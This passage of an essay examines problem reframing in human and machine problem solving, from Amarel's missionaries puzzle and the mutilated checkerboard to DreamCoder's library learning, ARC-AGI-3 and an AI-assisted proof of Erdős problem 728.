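In the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals, only 20 of the 32 possible arrangements of people and boat are safe. Having two missionaries and one cannibal on the left bank is unsafe, because it leaves one missionary with two cannibals on the right. Both banks are safe only if all the missionaries are together, or if each bank has equal numbers of both kinds. Amarel also proved that the rule against cannibals outnumbering missionaries in the boat is unnecessary, because a crossing that starts and ends with safe banks always has a safe boat.

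Next he used a symmetry. A solution run backwards is a solution for crossing in the opposite direction, so each state (M, C, B) has a mirror image, (3 − M, 3 − C, 1 − B). The puzzle takes eleven crossings. After five, the state is (1, 1, 0), and one missionary and one cannibal can row back to reach its mirror image, (2, 2, 1). The search can stop there because the last five crossings are the first five in reverse order.

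The final version jumps between a few bottleneck positions and fills in the details afterwards. It needs at most three jumps and almost no search, however many people there are.

A computer hardly needs to reframe the puzzle with three missionaries, since it can search all 32 states. Amarel notes that people find the puzzle harder because they can't remember many sequences of moves and avoid moves that look like a step back, such as the sixth crossing, which returns two people to the starting side. A solver with plenty of memory and time therefore has less reason to reframe. That may be one reason capable machines don't always do it, though memory and time won't help them on a board of a million squares.

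He also considered which of his own steps a machine could take. He thought that programs of the time could prove the boat rule superfluous and convert names into counts, and that finding symmetries would soon be possible. But these steps all depend on starting with a good description, and he saw "very little knowledge" of how a machine could choose the basic elements of such a description.

### How people find the switch

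*In Search of Insight* (Kaplan and Simon, 1990) examines how people solve the checkerboard puzzle. It compares the task to looking for a diamond in a huge dark room, where a person can grope around on the floor or give that up and look for the light switch.

Kaplan and Simon gave people four versions of the board: one blank, one with the usual colours, one with the words "black" and "pink" on the squares, and one with "bread" and "butter". People were quickest with "bread" and "butter", which draws attention to the squares coming in pairs, and slowest with the blank board. Kaplan and Simon argued that people search for a new formulation in much the same way as they search within the old one. A good rule for this search is to notice what never changes. For example, someone who keeps failing with one domino left over may see that the last two uncovered squares always have the same colour.

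Some researchers doubt that insight is ordinary search at a higher level. *What makes an insight problem?* describes an argument that it must be a special process because theories of step-by-step problem solving have explained so little of it, though the paper counts Kaplan and Simon's work as an exception. *Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight*, which tracked people's eye movements, found some support for both theories it compared. The better predictor was the one that attributes insight to a change in how the solver represents the problem, which usually comes after the solver gets stuck.

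Prior knowledge also matters. Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019), in *When the solution is on the doorstep*, found that chess experts did better on the checkerboard puzzle but had less of an "aha" feeling. The natural explanation is that chess players routinely think about the colours of squares, so the solution was closer to what they already knew. If so, the size of the leap a problem requires may depend on what the solver already knows.

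### The claim that machines can't switch

Roitblat applies the dark room analogy to AI. He argues that current models can grope on the floor or look for the switch, but can't change from one to the other unless their designers built in both. In his view, they can explain the colour argument because people have published it many times, but they could not solve an insight problem that has no known answer.

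His theoretical reason is that no step-by-step procedure can solve insight problems, because until the solver has the right structure, every attempt is wrong and nothing indicates which attempts are closer. But Kaplan and Simon, whose study he takes the metaphor from, thought that looking for the switch was itself a search, with its own clues. If they are right, an algorithm could solve insight problems, provided that it searches through formulations as well as moves.

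It is also unclear what counts as building in a strategy. AI companies don't program language models to use colouring arguments, but the models' training text includes many of them. If training on text about a method counts as building it in, hardly any evidence could refute the claim, and a student who learned colouring arguments at school would be no more insightful than the model.

A fair refutation of Roitblat's claim would need a problem with no published solution, stated in a way that doesn't suggest the new formulation. The system would have to find a formulation that contributes substantially to the solution, and people would have to be able to check the result. Ideally, there would also be a record of the system trying one approach, dropping it and taking up another. Refuting the more demanding version of the claim would require a formulation that nobody has used before on any problem.

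### Growing a vocabulary

DreamCoder, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues presented in 2021, is an algorithm that changes the terms in which it looks for solutions. People give it a set of tasks and a small programming language. It then repeats three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, with a neural network suggesting which functions to try.
2. It looks for a piece of code that its solutions have in common, and adds it to the language as a new function if this makes the whole description shorter.
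3. It trains the neural network on the solved tasks and on random programs in the enlarged language.

In the second step it tries to minimise

size of the library + total size of the programs written with it

DreamCoder measures size in terms of probabilities, but counting symbols gives the idea. Suppose the language has six symbols, +, −, ×, a, b and 1, and one solution is (a + b) × (a + b). With the operations written first, this is × + a b + a b, which has seven symbols. A function sq(u) = u × u would shorten the program to sq + a b, which has four. But the definition of sq also takes four symbols, one for its name and three for its content, so the total rises from seven to eight and the function isn't worth adding. Now suppose a second task has the solution (a − b) × (a − b). Without sq, the two programs take 14 symbols. With it, they take 8 and the definition takes 4, so the total is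 12. DreamCoder would now add squaring to its vocabulary, even though squaring wasn't in the language it was given.

The change shortens the search on the next task. To find (a + 1) × (a + 1) in the old language, which has six symbols, a blind search might have to go through 6⁷ = 279,936 strings of seven symbols. The new language has seven symbols, but the answer is only four symbols long, so there are only 7⁴ = 2,401 strings of that length.

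These savings build up because new functions can use earlier ones. DreamCoder learned to sort lists with a short program made of functions it had added itself. Ellis and colleagues estimated that a blind search for the same program in the original language would have taken over 10⁷² years. In another experiment, they gave it data from 60 physical laws and formulas, along with arithmetic and some general functions for handling lists. After eight rounds, it had found 93% of the laws and formulas. It first built operations on vectors, then a general pattern for inverse-square laws, which it used for both gravity and electric charge. The orbit transformers did not find Newton's law, but DreamCoder had an easier task because people had already picked out the relevant quantities for each law.

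This is real reframing, but it is limited. DreamCoder can't express anything in the new language that it couldn't express in the old one. The new language only makes some programs much easier to find, though the same is true of Amarel's counts. A more serious limitation is that DreamCoder learns from solutions it already has. It would add the colour argument to its library after solving several tiling problems, but a solver needs that argument for the first one, before there are any solutions to compress. People also chose the tasks and decided that shorter is better.

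Stitch (Bowers et al., 2023) finds shared functions thousands of times faster than DreamCoder's procedure. In LILO (Grand et al., 2023), a language model proposes programs, Stitch compresses them, and the model then names and describes each new function so that it can use the function later. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell et al., 2024) examined LEGO-Prover and TroVE, two systems that build libraries for mathematics, and found that they hardly ever reused what they had stored. Their gains seemed to come mainly from correcting their own mistakes and comparing several answers, rather than from the libraries.

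### Puzzles that only look familiar

A small change to the checkerboard puzzle makes the famous answer, "impossible", wrong. If the missing corners are both at the bottom of the board, they have different colours, and 31 dominoes can cover the remaining squares. Three horizontal dominoes fill the bottom row, and four fill each of the seven rows above. Anyone who still answers "impossible" has recognised the puzzle without checking whether the colour argument applies.

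Language models used to fall for changes like this often. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan and colleagues (2025) changed a phrase or so in simple school problems, and the performance of leading models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 dropped by as much as 60%. Those models are old now, and the result may not hold for their successors. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with Centaur, a language model trained on over ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It often kept predicting people's usual choices even when the instructions were missing or misleading.

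The tests can also be flawed. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models a puzzle closely related to the missionaries puzzle and reported that they failed as the number of travellers grew. Alex Lawsen pointed out that with six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution. Amarel's counts are enough to confirm this for six pairs, because they leave only 98 states to search. The scoring program gave credit only for a valid list of moves, so a model that identified the puzzle as unsolvable would have received none.

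Altered puzzles mostly test whether a system checks that an idea it already knows still applies. The games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, require more of a system, which has to infer both the rules and the goal. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people can solve all of the games, while the best AI model at the time scored 0.50%. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games). It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

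That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people must give a model its problem ready-made. Roitblat's answer to an earlier version of the benchmark, which used coloured-grid puzzles, was that a developer could in principle have people label all the plausible grids and transformations in advance, so that the model would only report their conclusions. This was never very plausible, since a 30-by-30 grid in ten colours allows 10⁹⁰⁰ patterns, although he is right that the puzzles use only a small part of that range. It seems even less plausible for games in which the player must act to learn anything.

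Still, someone designed each game with a definite goal, so the player recovers a formulation that already exists. The score also doesn't show whether the model replaced one theory of a game with another or started with a good guess. The gap between the two harnesses suggests that human engineering made a large difference.

### A proof that counts carries

In January 2026, two AI systems operated by Kevin Barreto solved problem 728 on a website that collects questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5.2 Pro worked on the mathematics, and Harmonic's Aristotle produced a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nat Sothanaphan then translated the result into ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*.

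The problem concerns factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. It asks when

a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!

and whether this can still happen, for infinitely many choices of the numbers, when a + b exceeds n by more than a given multiple of log n. Trying out numbers doesn't get far, because factorials quickly become enormous.

The proof first chooses n = 2m, a = m and b = m + k, so that k is the excess. If C(r, s) is the number of ways to choose s things out of r, the question becomes whether

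C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m)

Take m = 5, for which C(10, 5) = 252 = 2² × 3² × 7. When k is 2, C(7, 2) = 21, which divides 252. When k is 3, C(8, 3) = 56 = 2³ × 7, which doesn't divide 252 because 252 has only two factors of 2.

Ernst Kummer proved in 1852 that the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. His theorem reframes a question about dividing very large numbers as a question about the digits of m. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, and the sum 101 + 101 = 1010 involves two carries, so 2 divides C(10, 5) = 252 exactly twice.

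The number of times p divides C(m + k, k) is at most the number of times it divides some single number from m + 1 to m + k. So it's enough to find an m that produces many carries in every base and for which none of the next k numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of a prime.

Every value of m works for primes above 2k. If such a prime p divides m + i, where i is at most k, then the last digit of m in base p is p − i. This is more than half of p, so doubling it produces a carry. If a higher power of p divides m + i, the next digits are all p − 1, which also produce carries. For the smaller primes, the proof counts the bad values of m between M and 2M. For every large M, there are too few to fill the range, so a good value must exist.

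As with the checkerboard, the new formulation drops the objects in the question and keeps a quantity that is enough to answer it. The mathematician Terence Tao described the problem as solved more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt, and no earlier solution was known. That is good evidence against the claim that models can only repeat published solutions. The proof is also better evidence of reframing than a model's own account of its reasoning, because the reformulation is a necessary part of the proof. Richardson and colleagues note that a model's account often doesn't reflect the computation that produced the answer.

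The proof is weaker evidence of originality. Kummer's theorem is a standard tool for such questions, and Sothanaphan notes that the strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős himself and by Carl Pomerance. The systems found the right known idea for an open problem and adapted it. Much of human mathematics is done this way, but it isn't comparable to inventing the first colouring argument. The finished proof also doesn't show whether the systems tried another formulation first. Systems have become much better at mathematics since January, so this case doesn't show the limit of what they can do.

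### Who decides what the problem is

Taken literally, Erdős's question has a trivial answer, because if b = n, both sides are a! n! and each divides the other for every a. The people who discuss his problems on the website decided that he couldn't have meant this, and that a and b should both stay clearly below n. They based this restriction on a judgement about what was worth knowing, not on the logic of the question.

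Recasting divisibility as carries changes the formulation but keeps the goal, so we can test the new formulation by checking whether its solution also solves the original problem. Counting missionaries instead of naming them passes that test, and so does colouring the board. We can't test a new goal this way, because the old goal is what has changed, so something else has to make the new one better.

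Roitblat's example of flooding in Venice involves both framing a task and choosing which task to take on. Engineers could raise the city or put barriers at the entrance to the lagoon. These are two ways of framing the same task, and measuring the water level can help engineers choose between them. Whether to spend the money on cutting carbon emissions instead is a choice between tasks, which they cannot make by measuring the water in Venice.

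Richardson and colleagues are sceptical about both kinds of change. They classified nine kinds of AI system and concluded that none frames the problem it is working on. When a test fails, for example, a coding agent usually changes its plan but keeps its understanding of the task. If the instructions allow more than one interpretation, it mostly picks one without mentioning that it had a choice. Only "AI scientists" appear to frame problems, but they propose and rank hypotheses by fixed criteria, within an objective that a person supplied.

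Richardson and colleagues seem right about objectives, but almost by definition, since people launch all of these systems for a purpose. Their claim about understanding a task is more open to question. In the Erdős proof, a system changed how a problem was expressed, regardless of who set the goal. Richardson and colleagues use "framing" to mean both choosing worthwhile questions and revising how to think about a question, which makes current systems seem more uniformly limited than they are.

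One useful proposed experiment would give a solver a problem that is worded as if it had a single answer but lacks the information to determine one. It would test whether the solver notices, considers different readings and holds off from a confident answer. Another proposal is to build systems that store the problem separately from the candidate answer, so that a surprising result could change either. These systems would be rewarded for reframing, so someone would have to decide which reframings deserve a reward.

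*Problem Learning* (Zhang, 2021) proposes letting machines find their own research problems. Zhang divides machine learning into six parts: the problem, the representation, the model, the loss, the optimizer and the measure of success. He observes that researchers had begun to automate all of these except the problem, which they mostly left to experts. He suggests that machines could generate new problems by combining, generalising or splitting up old ones, or by learning from failures. Selecting problems is harder than generating them, because Zhang wants only "valid and ethical" ones. His examples of what to exclude, such as predicting a person's sexual orientation, rest on human values that the machine would need some way to acquire.

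*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested how far agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 could take research questions that people had chosen, using the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The outcome was similar when GPT-5.6 Sol worked on one of the papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may be hard to please with a different answer. Even so, the results suggest that running experiments well isn't enough to turn an open question into research that specialists accept.

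OpenAI makes a similar division in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, but wrote that "people still set our research priorities". This describes how OpenAI organises its work and doesn't prove that the systems would choose priorities badly. A company has good reasons to set its own priorities even if its models could suggest sensible ones, and as long as it does, there will be little evidence of how well the models would choose.
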